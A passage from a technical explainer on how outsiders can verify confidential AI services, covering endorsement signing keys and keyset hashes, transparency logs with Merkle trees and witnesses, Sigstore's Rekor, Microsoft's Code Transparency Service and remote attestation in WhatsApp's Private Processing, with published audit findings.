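Google's signed endorsement gives some protection against a rogue employee who cannot get at the signing key. It gives little assurance to a customer who worries about Google itself, because it depends on Google's own procedures, and Google or anyone who stole the key could use it to sign a one-off build. Transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* notes that signing software updates gives no visibility of a malicious update sent to one targeted user after the signing key is stolen.

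The launch endorsement also has no expiry date. The published format includes a timestamp and a security version number, but customers have to decide how old an endorsement they will accept.

Google does better in google-parfait's *Confidential Federated Compute*, a project that analyses data from people's phones inside TEEs. It has instructions for matching endorsements in the public log to binaries that anyone can rebuild, so an outsider can test what the developer signed.

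### Why the verifier needs a list of keys

So far the verifier has checked signatures with "a key that it accepts". It can't rely on a single key for long, because developers regularly replace, or rotate, their signing keys. deeglaze says rotation limits the damage from losing a key and prevents one key from being used so many times that its security suffers. Google's firmware team rotates its signing keys with essentially every release.

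When a developer rotates signing keys, the periods when the old and new keys are valid overlap. Suppose the summary server's developer signs the 1 December endorsement with key 7 and switches to key 8 a week later. The first endorsement is valid until 15 December, so phones must accept both keys for a week, after which the developer can retire key 7. If a thief copies key 7, the developer has to withdraw it at once, which also invalidates every legitimate endorsement signed with it.

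A component's keyset is the list of keys whose signatures count for that component. Restricting each keyset to one component prevents someone who steals the key for the service's least important program from endorsing a replacement for the model server. The IETF's architecture likewise defines a trust anchor, the key that a verifier accepts without further proof, as a public key together with data limiting what the key is authoritative for.

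A keyset needs a name, so that an auditor can ask for "all endorsements signed by the model server's keys" without listing the keys. Google uses a digest for this, the keyset hash. NCC Group's report includes the recipe, which joins three values with single spaces: the address of the keystore (the internal service that holds the keys), a configuration ID and the name of the key. For the component that runs the model, the result is this line:

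```
blade:keystore-signing-prod-fastconfig 78653 tr_pi_model_server_tpu_verifying_key
```

The SHA-256 digest of that line, with no line break at the end, is the keyset hash. The auditor gives it to Oak's tool, which lists the endorsements signed with any version of the key.

The keyset hash is computed from key names, not the public keys themselves. This is convenient because the hash stays the same through every rotation, but it also stays the same if an intruder adds a key to the list. Unlike a file's digest, the keyset hash identifies only a label, and whoever controls the keystore decides which keys that label stands for.

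### When two keysets share a hash

NCC Group noticed a flaw in the label itself. It found no specification of which characters the three values may contain. If they may contain spaces, different values can produce the same line:

| Keystore address | Configuration ID | Key name | Joined line |
|---|---|---|---|
| david | alice bob | charlie | david alice bob charlie |
| david | alice | bob charlie | david alice bob charlie |

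The lines are identical, so their SHA-256 digests are too. The collision comes from the recipe, which discards the boundaries between values before hashing, rather than from a weakness in SHA-256. Someone able to create the second keyset in Google's keystore could then have endorsements that appear under the same hash as the first keyset's.

NCC Group judged the impact to be minimal as far as it knew the system, and the spaces in Google's real line support that judgment. The recipe always adds exactly two spaces, and Google's line contains exactly two, so neither can belong to a name and only one set of three values could have produced the line. An attacker therefore can't imitate it by putting spaces inside the values. Confusion is possible only for a keyset whose genuine names contain a space, so a rule that forbids spaces in names would fix the problem completely if it were enforced.

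A sturdier method is to write the length of each value in front of it:

```
5:david9:alice bob7:charlie
5:david5:alice11:bob charlie
```

A program parsing the first line reads 5, skips the colon, takes exactly five characters and then reads the next number. Each number gives the length of the value after it, so spaces, colons and digits inside a name don't affect where the value ends. The two lines are different, so they have different digests.

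A structured format such as JSON also avoids this ambiguity by putting each item in quotation marks, so `["david","alice bob","charlie"]` is a different list from `["david","alice","bob charlie"]`. But an extra space between two items changes the digest without changing the list, so everyone has to agree on one exact way to write each list. deeglaze rejected an existing standard for signed firmware measurements partly because it used XML and would have needed an algorithm to put documents into a standard form.

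Joining names is a common practice. Another Google format, described in Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, joins the IDs of the keys that signed a program into a single string, separated by equals signs, as in `aKey1=bKey3=zKey2`. This is safe as long as no ID can contain an equals sign. NCC Group recommended that Google specify the permitted values for keyset hashes and provide a tool to check them and compute the hash.

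### An endorsement signed by anybody

Google's document did not explain how to validate the endorsement keys. NCC Group concluded that the process would "pass" for arbitrary keys, including malicious or compromised ones. An auditor following the document could have been fooled this way even with a perfect encoding, and much more simply than through an encoding flaw.

An attacker could build a version of the summary server that copies every message. Its digest is 5e1f. The attacker generates a pair of keys on a laptop, writes an endorsement for 5e1f with sensible dates and all the right claims, and signs it. If the auditor receives the endorsement together with the attacker's public key, every check in the list succeeds, because the signature is valid, the digest matches, the dates are current and no claim is missing.

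NCC Group had examined the code that checks signatures and found that it used the cryptography correctly. It was still unclear which keys were Google's. The keyset hash might have settled this, but NCC Group also asked Google to clarify where auditors should get those hashes. Google's document linked to an open issue in its internal tracker titled "These hashes should be shared somewhere".

This was a gap in the instructions for auditors. NCC Group did not report that Google's production servers accept arbitrary keys, and those servers rely on internal systems that the instructions don't describe. But outsiders can rely only on the checks they can make themselves, and this one would have given the same result whether or not an attacker was involved. Google later said it had fixed a separate problem with how the tool handled bad input, but the published report records no fix for the endorsement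 keys.

Other tools leave the same decision to the user. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a log called Rekor. The command in Sigstore's documentation for looking up a Rekor entry requires the user to supply the public key. It can confirm that the log has an entry made with that key, but not that the key belongs to the developer.

An older version of Sigstore's code could take the log's public key from signed metadata, accept a copy the user had obtained separately, or fetch it from the log's own server. With the last option, users relied on the log's operator for the key they needed to check the log.

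### Five ways to settle whose keys count

The most direct remedy is for the developer to build the public keys into the phone's client software, so that an attacker has to change that software to substitute another key. Private AI Compute already does something similar with a different key, the one phones use to encrypt data for Google's front-end server. NCC Group describes that public key as "meant to be hardcoded in the client code or at least its configuration".

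Researchers can extract a built-in key from copies of the app on different phones and check that everyone has the same one. Rotating the key is awkward because each new key needs a software update, and some people don't install updates for months.

Developers usually get around this by building in a long-lived root key, which signs certificates for the short-lived keys used for everyday signing. Google's firmware endorsements use a chain of two keys. The root key needs much better protection than the others. deeglaze wanted to keep it offline, on a hardware security module in a secure room. Others vetoed this as too time-consuming, so the key went into a hardware module in Google's cloud service instead. Anyone who verifies Google's firmware is therefore trusting both whoever can operate that module and whoever delivers the root certificate to them.

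An outside company can hold the root of trust instead. Lagonsin (2026), in *DigiCert launches trust checks for Google Cloud workloads*, reported that DigiCert, which issues certificates for websites, would act as a third-party root of trust for confidential computing on Google Cloud. A certificate from DigiCert, rather than Google, can then establish whose key signed something, but the holder of the key still chooses what to sign.

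The second remedy is a signed root file, as in The Update Framework (TUF), the best-known design of this kind. The client starts with a copy of the file, which lists the keys for each role, how many of them must sign, and when the file expires. To change the list, the holders of the root keys sign a new version. The client accepts it only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed, so the client can follow many key rotations without a software update.

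Suppose the summary server's root has five key holders and requires three signatures. A thief who steals two keys can't produce enough signatures, and a developer who loses two still has enough left to sign. Users have to trust that their first copy of the root file is genuine and that no three holders will collude. If all five holders work for the operator, the arrangement doesn't restrain the operator.

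Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, replaces long-lived signing keys with identities. The signer creates a new key pair and logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Fulcio then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the new public key to that identity. The signer uses the private key once and discards it, so no one can steal it later. The verifier keeps a list of acceptable identities instead of keys, such as the release workflow in the summary server's GitHub repository. The verifier also needs a trustworthy timestamp to show that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

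This helps a good deal with careless key storage, but the verifier must now trust Fulcio, the identity provider and everyone who can take over the account or edit the workflow. The developer's choice of provider also matters. If Google endorsed its own binaries with identities that Google had confirmed, an outsider worried about Google would gain very little. The verifier must still learn from somewhere which identity to expect, or it will accept an attacker's genuine certificate for the attacker's own account.

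A fourth remedy is to log the keys themselves. The operator would publish each change to a keyset in a public log, and phones would refuse any key not in the log. This would fix the weakness in Google's keyset hash, because the log would tie the label to particular keys at particular times. An intruder could still add a key, but could no longer do so secretly to target one victim.

However, someone has to read the log and recognise a bad entry. In Google TrustFabric's example, only the phone maker can tell that a logged update is not one of its own. Similarly, outsiders watching the log would see that a ninth key had been added to the summary server's keyset on Tuesday night, but they couldn't tell whether this was a routine rotation or the work of an intruder. They could ask the developer, who would have to answer in public.

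The last remedy is to require several signatures on every endorsement. Approval by two teams in one company, which Trail of Bits recommended to Meta, protects users from a single corrupt or careless employee and from a thief who gets only one key. It doesn't protect them from a decision by the company itself. To guard against that, at least one required signer has to work elsewhere, such as at an auditing firm that refuses to sign until it has read the source.

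Requiring an outside signature is the only one of these measures that can stop the operator from acting alone, which is probably why operators find it unattractive. The signer could delay an urgent security fix or go out of business. If the operator pays the signer, users have to judge how often the signer would refuse to sign.

A careful design would combine these remedies by building in a root key, letting it authorise short-lived keys, logging every key and asking an outsider to countersign. Without the outsider, the other measures establish only that the right party signed. In the SolarWinds attack, the altered updates carried the company's own valid signature, so any check of the key would have succeeded. The check also succeeds if an operator knowingly signs a binary that copies messages, and in that case there is no theft to discover afterwards.

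Oak's threat model treats the host's operating system and the company running the machines as untrusted, and the maker of the TEE as trusted. Project Oak puts the software's developers in a separate category, "trusted-but-transparent". Users depend on them, and a bad endorsement from them will be accepted. The design relies on the developers having to publish the signed endorsement where other people can find it.

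## Transparency logs: showing that an endorsement was made public

A transparency log is a public list built so that outsiders can detect whether a developer has deleted an endorsement or shown one list to researchers and another to a victim. If the endorsements were only posted on a website, a developer could do either without being detected.

Suppose the summary server's developer endorses 5e1f, the version that copies every message, for one journalist's phone. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, point out that the developer could present this version as a security update. The journalist wouldn't notice, because the service would give the same answers as before.

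A log doesn't prevent this attack, and the journalist's messages may be exposed before anyone checks the log. But if phones accept only logged endorsements, the developer has to leave signed evidence that it cannot take back. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes this as the operator staking its reputation to give other people time to check the entries.

Website security already works this way through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. By 2023 it held more than 10 billion certificates. According to Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, it has pushed certificate authorities to follow the industry's rules, since those that don't risk being removed from the lists that browsers trust, as some have been.

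### A tree of eight entries

A phone can't download a whole log every time it connects. A Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until only one is left, lets it check a single entry with a handful of digests. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give two formulas for building the tree. With SHA-256 as the hash function, they are:

```
leaf digest of entry d      = SHA-256(0x00 || d)
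node digest of two children = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)
```

The symbol || means that the values are joined end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. A log with eight entries, d0 to d7, gives this tree, in which L5 is the leaf digest of d5, and N45 is the node above L4 and L5:

```
                        root
                 /                \
             N03                    N47
           /     \                /     \
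        N01       N23          N45       N67
       /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
      L0   L1   L2   L3      L4   L5   L6   L7
```

Suppose d5 is the entry for the endorsement of binary 91c0. Its inclusion proof consists of three digests: L4, N67 and N03. A phone that has the entry, the proof and the root makes four calculations:

1. L5 = SHA-256(0x00 || d5)
2. N45 = SHA-256(0x01 || L4 || L5)
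3. N47 = SHA-256(0x01 || N45 || N67)
4. root = SHA-256(0x01 || N03 || N47)

If the last result equals the root the phone already has, d5 is in the log. The entry's position determines the order in which to join the digests. Position 5 is 101 in binary. Reading these digits from right to left, the phone puts the digest from the proof on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0.

To fake a proof for an entry that isn't in the tree, the log's operator would have to find other inputs that hash to the same root, which is impractical with SHA-256.

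For a log of n entries, a proof needs at most log₂ n digests, rounded up, so doubling the size of the log adds only one digest. At 32 bytes per digest, a proof needs at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes, for a million entries and 30 digests, or 960 bytes, for a billion.

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent a forgery. Without them, N45 would be the digest of L4 and L5 joined together. Someone could then present those 64 bytes as an entry, and the remaining digests would appear to prove that the log contained it. With the prefixes, the same 64 bytes have different digests as an entry and as a node.

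### Checkpoints and split views

An inclusion proof is trustworthy only if the root it leads to is, so the log publishes checkpoints, which are signed statements of the log's name, number of entries and root at a given moment. Anyone with a checkpoint can verify inclusion proofs offline.

A consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Suppose a researcher saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The proof consists of N03, N45 and N67. The researcher first computes the old root, SHA-256(0x01 || N03 || N45), and compares it with the saved one. The researcher then joins N45 and N67 to get N47, and joins N03 and N47 to get the new root. If the log's operator had altered entry d2 in the meantime, N03 would be different, and no set of digests could produce both roots.

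But a dishonest log operator can keep two trees, showing the journalist's phone one in which d5 is the endorsement of 5e1f and everybody else one in which d5 is harmless. Both trees have valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this attack, called a split view, defeats the audits in their design, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

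A split view is risky for the log's operator because two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots prove misconduct to anyone who sees both. The operator also has to keep the journalist on the false tree permanently, since no consistency proof can connect the two trees. That may not be hard, though, if the journalist's phone never compares checkpoints with anyone.

### Witnesses

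Outside services called witnesses compare a log's checkpoints and add their own signatures, called cosignatures. Before signing a checkpoint, a witness requires a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it signed for that log. It has to store only that one checkpoint per log, so witnesses are cheap to run, and some organisations run them for free.

If phones refuse checkpoints without cosignatures, the operator also has to get a cosignature for the false tree it shows the journalist, and an honest witness that has already signed the public tree will refuse. One witness isn't enough, because a cosignature means only that nobody has shown that particular witness a split view (Sigsum, 2022). The operator could send the false tree to a witness that has never seen the public one.

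Phones and the people who read the log should therefore both require several cosignatures. If there are n witnesses, and a phone requires p cosignatures and a reader requires r, then at least p + r − n witnesses must have signed both checkpoints. In Valsorda's example, phones accept any 3 out of 10, so readers need 8 to ensure that at least one witness signed both.

Valsorda's demonstration server, which looks up people's encryption keys, requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, one of which belongs to Valsorda's own organisation. Any two different pairs of these witnesses share one member, and that witness has to be honest. An operator who controlled it could pair it with the second witness to approve one tree and with the third to approve another. Readers could prevent this by insisting on all three cosignatures, but then they would have no acceptable checkpoint if a single witness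 went offline.

### Monitors

A witness checks that the log has only grown, not what its entries contain, so if the developer openly logs an endorsement for 5e1f, every witness will cosign the checkpoint. Noticing the bad entry is the job of a monitor, who reads each new entry and looks for any that shouldn't be there.

A transparency log protects people only if somebody monitors it. Valsorda compares an unmonitored log to backups that nobody restores. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (Trail of Bits, 2025) makes the same point about Trail of Bits' work on rekor-monitor, a tool that alerts software developers to unexpected uses of their signing identity.

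That kind of alert helps an honest developer whose key has been stolen, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, who already knows about the bad entry. A confidential AI service therefore needs at least some outside monitors. They can't tell from the log which keys or releases are legitimate, but they can notice an endorsement that matches no announced release, ask for the binary, and publicly report the operator's refusal if it doesn't provide one.

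An attacker can also hide a malicious entry from a monitor without forging anything. Sigsum (2021) describes an attack in which the monitor receives only old checkpoints. It gets a genuine but outdated view of the log, while the victim's phone accepts a newer checkpoint that includes the malicious entry. Nobody could prove that the log or its witnesses did anything wrong. The remedy is to timestamp each checkpoint, have witnesses check that the time is roughly right, and have monitors raise an alarm when the newest checkpoint they can get is too old. This is easy to forget. Valsorda's own demonstration originally left it out, and the fix took about 15 lines of code.

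### Rekor

Oak's endorsements go into Sigstore's log, Rekor. A typical entry holds the digest of the signed file (here, the endorsement statement), the signature, and the signer's public key or certificate. Someone who finds the entry learns that a certain key signed a certain file, but needs the file to see that it concerns binary 91c0. The newest version of Rekor doesn't store such statements, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* tells developers to keep them alongside their software.

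A verifier must check that the entry matches the file in hand, as well as that the entry is in the log. GitLab's *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* (2026) describes how Cosign, Sigstore's verification tool, could be tricked into accepting an entry unrelated to the file, its signature or its key. An attacker with a developer's stolen identity could have attached the proof for an unrelated entry and kept the malicious signature out of the log.

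The original Rekor lets people search for entries by the digest of a file or by public key. Searching by key is more useful for auditing an operator because it should list everything the key has signed. But the search index isn't part of the Merkle tree, so no proof will reveal if it leaves out an entry. Sigstore described the index as a "best-effort service". An auditor who wants to be sure that a key signed nothing else has to read the whole log.

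Rekor grows by about 20 million entries a week, according to Sigstore's *Client statistics*. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains why the company gave up on monitoring the original log for misuse of the identity that signs releases of AICR, one of its software projects. The identity has no fixed public key to search for, so NVIDIA would have had to read every entry, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew.

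Rekor v2, released in October 2025, makes this practical. It stores the log as static files of 256 entries each, and NVIDIA found that it could scan them about a hundred times faster, enough for one machine to keep up with the log. Rekor v2 has no search index, but Sigstore plans a replacement whose answers people can verify. In the meantime, Sigstore offers a public database copy of Rekor, which is easy to search but isn't guaranteed to be complete either.

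Sigstore originally planned to move everyone to v2 within months, but in 2026 it decided to keep the original version as its public service's default "for the foreseeable future". Switching to v2 requires changes in users' software, and Sigstore expects that the coming move to signatures that quantum computers can't break will require more. It would rather not disrupt users twice. Developers can choose v2, as NVIDIA did, but those who use the default settings still record their signatures in a log that is very slow to monitor in full.

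Witnessing is also unfinished. Rekor's developers enabled it in v2 in November 2025, which lets the log collect cosignatures. Users benefit only if their software rejects checkpoints that lack them. Most witnesses were not ready for production in the first half of 2026. Transparency.dev listed test and staging witnesses run by Google's TrustFabric team, which was still preparing a production one. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* described a similar position at a network company.

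TrustFabric has also placed 15 small witness devices with custodians around the world. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* acknowledges that they all depend on a single team's reputation. That team works for Google, so these witnesses offer the least reassurance to people who want to check on Google.

### Microsoft's Code Transparency Service

Rekor records signatures without judging whether the software behind them meets any standard. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a log that applies rules first. Their Code Transparency Service handles an update to the summary server like this:

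1. The developer signs a claim containing the new binary's digest and submits it.
2. The service checks the claim against its registration policy. If the claim fails, it isn't logged.
3. The service adds the claim to a public ledger and returns a receipt, which contains the signed root of a Merkle tree and the digests needed to reach it.
4. When a phone connects, the server presents the claim and the receipt with its attestation report, and the phone verifies them without contacting the service.

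The basic policy requires a well-formed claim and a valid signature from a key that belonged to the developer at the time. Stricter policies can require that the source came from the project's main branch, that a trusted builder compiled it, or that the developer deposited the binary in storage outside its own control. The storage requirement matters most to an auditor because, without it, an operator could log the digest of a malicious binary and then delete the binary, leaving nothing to examine.

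A receipt can also show that an entry is the latest for its program, whereas an ordinary inclusion proof shows only that the entry is in the log. For example, the service can certify that a claim registered three months ago was still the newest yesterday. If phones accept only receipts less than a day old, an attacker can't bring back last year's vulnerable release.

The service runs in TEEs, and a group of members votes on changes to its rules. If someone breaks into a TEE, the service might issue receipts for claims it never logged. Auditors can replay the ledger to find claims that broke the policy. They can also use a receipt that doesn't match the ledger as signed proof against the service. The company hosting the ledger could cut off their access to it, so the designers recommend keeping copies elsewhere.

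The 2023 prototype could register 1,550 claims a second, far more than any one AI service would need. The team used it to build and record several open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the AI model server Triton. The prototype's ledger software is the Confidential Consortium Framework, one of the programs that Wilde and colleagues had trouble reproducing. Auditors who want to verify the log's own code therefore face the usual problems with reproducing a build.

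### WhatsApp's log at Cloudflare

WhatsApp uses a much simpler design. Before Meta puts a new artifact into service, it sends the artifact's digest to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which returns a signature. Servers present that signature to phones as a "transparency proof". But Meta notes in the October 2026 edition of its white paper that the proof relies on "a simple log maintained by a third party" rather than a Merkle tree.

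Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* documents the service, which the company built to audit directories of encryption keys for messaging apps. Cloudflare signs each digest together with the time it arrived and a sequence number called an epoch. Epochs must go up by one each time. Cloudflare also rejects any digest it has already logged, so Meta can't give an expired image a new date by resubmitting its digest. Only the log's owner can add entries, but anyone can read them. For key directories, Cloudflare can also fetch and check cryptographic proofs that a log has changed correctly, but a plain list of digests has no such proofs.

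Meta divides the list into twelve namespaces, including separate ones for disk images, models and prompts. Each namespace has its own expiry schedule, with disk image entries expiring after weeks and model entries after months. Meta also publishes a list of revoked artifacts every three hours, and the signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. An attacker who withholds the newest list can therefore keep a revoked artifact in use for about a day.

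Cloudflare's signature resembles the signed timestamp that a Certificate Transparency log gives to a website, because both are statements by the log's operator that it has recorded something. But anyone with a Certificate Transparency timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and an operator that can't supply one reveals that its statement was false. With WhatsApp's log, a researcher can only look up the epoch in Cloudflare's public list and check whether the digest matches.

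### Which attacks each log reveals

| Attack | Rekor | Code Transparency Service | WhatsApp's log at Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer logs a doctored binary meant for one victim | Monitors can find the entry | The policy may block it; otherwise monitors can find it | Monitors can find the digest |
| The log's operator alters or deletes an old entry | The next consistency proof fails | The new ledger no longer matches old receipts | Somebody must have kept a copy of the list or a signature |
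| The log's operator shows the victim a separate log | Witnesses refuse to cosign, if phones require cosignatures | Somebody must compare the victim's receipt with the public ledger | Somebody must compare the victim's signature with the public list |
| An attacker runs an old release with known flaws | The log doesn't help; the endorsement must expire | Phones can require a recent receipt | Entries expire, and Meta can revoke them |
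| Whom users must trust | Rekor's operators, or enough of the witnesses | The TEE's maker, the service's code and its voting members | Cloudflare |

Even with a Merkle tree, WhatsApp's users would have to rely on the log's operator to show everyone the same entries, unless the log also had witnesses. Cloudflare's independence from Meta probably matters more to users today than the lack of a Merkle tree, because Meta would need Cloudflare's help or Cloudflare's signing key to hide a doctored binary from the public list.

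But users can't reduce their dependence on Cloudflare while the log remains a plain list. With a Merkle tree, outsiders could compare the entire log using one 32-byte root, and witnesses at several companies could cosign it. Building this would take little work for a company like Meta. Valsorda added a Merkle tree log, privacy protections and witness cosignatures to the demonstration server in fewer than 500 lines of code.

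### What an inclusion proof leaves open

A logged statement can be false even if its inclusion proof is valid. If the developer endorses 5e1f as storing no messages, the log will accept the endorsement, and its inclusion proof will be as valid as the one for 91c0. Even the Code Transparency Service can check only what its policy covers, such as who signed a claim and how a builder compiled the program.

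The proof also doesn't show that anyone has read the binary, or even that anyone could, since the log holds only a digest. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect only a limited number of organisations to carry out audits, because audits are expensive, but they argue that everyone benefits from them because all users share the same log. That is reasonable if the audits happen, but if each possible auditor assumes that another has examined 5e1f, it can stay in service indefinitely without being audited, even though its endorsement is public.

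The log also doesn't record which program a particular server is running. An operator could endorse and log binary 91c0, wait for auditors to approve it, and then run a different binary, 5e1f, on the server that the journalist's phone connects to. That server could send the phone 91c0's genuine endorsement and inclusion proof, and both would pass every check described so far.

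## Remote attestation: matching the running machine to a digest

Remote attestation detects this kind of swap. If the journalist's server has loaded 5e1f, its processor signs a report containing the measurement of 5e1f. The endorsement and inclusion proof for 91c0 don't match that report, so the phone closes the connection before sending any messages.

A server loads a lot of software between power-on and its first request, but its processor measures only the earliest part, so the rest needs other checks. WhatsApp's Private Processing shows how these checks fit together and how they can fail. Meta describes the design in its white paper, and *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes how Trail of Bits tried to defeat an early version.

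### One boot, layer by layer

Phones connect to a CVM called the orchestrator, which passes work to CVMs called predictors. The predictors run the language model on GPUs. Meta's white paper describes the predictor boot sequence below.

The physical server, or host, runs a hypervisor, a program that creates and manages virtual machines. Meta's staff control both, so the design treats them as possible attackers. AMD's chip also contains the Secure Processor, a small separate processor with its own operating system. Before the virtual machine starts, the Secure Processor hashes the virtual machine's initial memory contents. This hash, called the launch digest, is the measurement of the firmware, kernel, command line and first small file system.

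That first file system contains the SHA-256 digest of the root file system, which holds the rest of the operating system. If a Meta engineer adds one line to a script in the root file system, its digest no longer matches the stored one and the check fails, unless the engineer also updates the stored digest. That update changes the first file system, which changes the launch digest. The launch digest therefore covers the root file system indirectly, although the Secure Processor never measures it.

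Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) note in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, NCC Group's audit of the same system, that Meta protects the root file system with dm-verity. This Linux feature arranges the digests of a disk's blocks in a Merkle tree and checks each block when the machine reads it.

The predictor then checks its GPU, because the launch digest doesn't cover the hardware attached to the machine. An insider could attach a device that imitates an NVIDIA GPU, records all the data it receives, and passes the work to a real GPU whose protections are switched off.

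To rule this out, the predictor requests a separate attestation report from the GPU, which measures its own firmware and settings as it starts and signs the results. Meta downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU's firmware and drivers in advance, and the host passes them to the predictor, which compares them with the GPU's report. Meta also hard-codes the GPU firmware versions it allows. If any check fails, the predictor shuts down. Otherwise, its NVIDIA driver sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU.

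In the version that Trail of Bits examined in February 2025, the predictors switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never requested an attestation report, so a fake GPU would have gone undetected. Meta first fixed this by building NVIDIA's reference values into the image, where the launch digest covered them. Supplying the values at boot instead makes updates easier, but it lets the host pass false ones, so the predictor also has to confirm that they came from NVIDIA.

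Outsiders can't examine this step as closely as the earlier ones. Bakos Lang and colleagues found in 2025 that NVIDIA had not published the details of how its attestation works, and that Meta relied on NVIDIA's own software to check the attestation reports.

The last layer is the application, which runs in a container, a package that holds a program with the files it needs and isolates it from the rest of the operating system. The host puts the container in a shared folder with its transparency proof, the signature from Cloudflare's log. A program called the package loader copies the container into the CVM, hashes it, and checks the digest against the proof. It handles model weights and prompts in a similar way.

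The loader starts the container only once per boot, so the host can't replace it after the check. Running a different version requires a restart.

Keeping the application separate lets Meta update it without releasing a new operating system image, and researchers need to examine only the part that changed. But the launch digest is the same whichever container the machine runs. The attestation agent, which is software in the root file system, therefore adds the containers' proofs to every attestation.

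This is weaker evidence than a hardware measurement. When Meta proposed the design, Hess and colleagues warned that a malicious application that escaped its container could make the machine report false container digests. They advised Meta to refuse any package without a valid transparency proof, so that an attacker would at least have to put the malicious package in the public log. Meta's loader now checks for a valid proof.

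A chain like this works only if a failed check stops the boot. When Trail of Bits altered one of the logged files, the checking program correctly failed with an error, but the main service started anyway because the start-up settings mistakenly didn't make it depend on the check. Meta fixed this, and the auditors confirmed that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

### Tying the report to one connection

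To stop an impostor from passing on another machine's report, WhatsApp ties each report to the key for one connection. It uses a variant of the protocol that secures websites, called RA-TLS (remote attestation over Transport Layer Security), in which the attestation report takes the place of a certificate authority. A connection to the orchestrator works like this:

1. The phone sends a nonce, which is a random number that it uses only once.
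2. The attestation agent inside the CVM creates a new key pair.
3. The agent assembles a bundle containing the nonce, AMD's certificates for the chip, and the transparency proofs for the CVM and everything it loaded later.
4. The agent gives the Secure Processor the digests of the public key and the bundle. The Secure Processor puts them in a report with the launch digest and its firmware versions, and signs the report with a key specific to that chip.
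5. The agent sends the phone a certificate containing the public key, the bundle and the signed report.
6. The phone checks AMD's signatures, recomputes both digests, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. The rest of the connection setup proves that the server holds the matching private key.

Each element blocks a different attack:

| Element | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
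| The chip's signature | Write a false report on an ordinary computer |
| The launch digest | Boot an altered image on a genuine chip |
| The digest of the public key | Forward a genuine report with the attacker's own key, then decrypt the messages |
| The digest of the bundle | Keep the report but replace the proofs, hiding which container is running |
| The nonce | Reuse an old report with a key stolen from an earlier session |
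| The firmware versions | Use a chip whose firmware has known holes |

Suppose an engineer places a relay between the phone and a genuine orchestrator. If the relay forwards everything unchanged, it receives only encrypted traffic. If it substitutes its own public key, the key's digest no longer matches the one in the report, and the engineer can't forge a matching report without the chip's signing key.

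The certificate also has a signature made with the server's own private key, because standard software expects one, but Bakos Lang and colleagues say it has no real security value. Hess and colleagues add that many TLS programs don't check such signatures, so an attacker may be able to alter other parts of the certificate. The phone can detect any change to the bundle because the report contains the bundle's digest.

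RA-TLS shows the phone which software holds the TLS key, but not who owns the chip. This gap matters if someone has extracted the signing key from a chip elsewhere, which would be a hardware weakness.

The orchestrator makes the same kind of check before it forwards messages to a predictor, so the phone relies on the orchestrator's code to reject a predictor that fails. The predictors don't check the orchestrator. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this by temporarily replacing the orchestrator with a hostile program, using it to break into a predictor, and then restoring the real orchestrator. The real orchestrator would then send users' messages to the compromised predictor, because its report would still look correct. The main defence is predictor software that handles hostile requests safely.

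### The scope and results of the audit

Six Trail of Bits consultants examined the system from 3 to 28 February 2025. They spent 12 engineer-weeks on it: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. Meta gave them its source code, documents and access to deployed machines. They assumed attackers could be Meta employees with physical access to the servers.

The consultants attempted no physical attacks and didn't review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware, Cloudflare's log, or the open-source model software in depth. They commented on the plan for containers but didn't review the code, so the audit gives little assurance about the layer that now holds WhatsApp's application.

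According to Hess and colleagues, Trail of Bits reported 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. The firm then spent five engineer-days in April and May checking Meta's fixes, and confirmed one more partial fix in August. By the final report of 26 August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four. The eight unresolved issues were all low-severity or informational.

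Meta resolved six of the eight high-severity issues. It only partly resolved the other two: the lack of reproducible images and the failure to tie reports to chips that Meta owns. Trail of Bits published a shorter account of the main lessons in April 2026.

NCC Group started its own review in late January 2025. It spent 115 person-days, reported 21 findings, and considered 16 of them fixed by the end. heise's *Writing Help*, a news report on both audits, adds the two totals to get 49 vulnerabilities, but this counts several flaws twice. The two teams found some of the same flaws independently, but each also missed flaws that the other found, so there were probably others that neither found.

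Four of Trail of Bits' high-severity findings show how a report can be valid and still mislead the phone. Meta has fixed all four.

### Configuration loaded after the measurement

CVMs need some settings that vary from server to server, such as port numbers. In the early version of Private Processing, the host supplied these on a virtual disk, which the CVM read after the Secure Processor had computed the launch digest. One file on the disk set environment variables, named values that Linux passes to programs when they start.

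One such variable, `LD_PRELOAD`, makes a program load a chosen library before its own code. In the attack described in finding TOB-WAPI-13, an engineer with access to the host saves a malicious library as `evil.json` in the disk folder that holds the transparency proofs. The CVM copies every file in that folder whose name ends in `.json`, including the library. The engineer then sets `LD_PRELOAD` to the library's location.

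When the CVM starts, the library runs with full administrator rights and replaces the main service with a version that leaks messages. The launch digest doesn't change because it doesn't cover the disk, so phones accept the machine as genuine.

Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variable names, which excludes `LD_PRELOAD`. Values can have at most 50 characters and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes, so they can't include a file path, which needs a slash.

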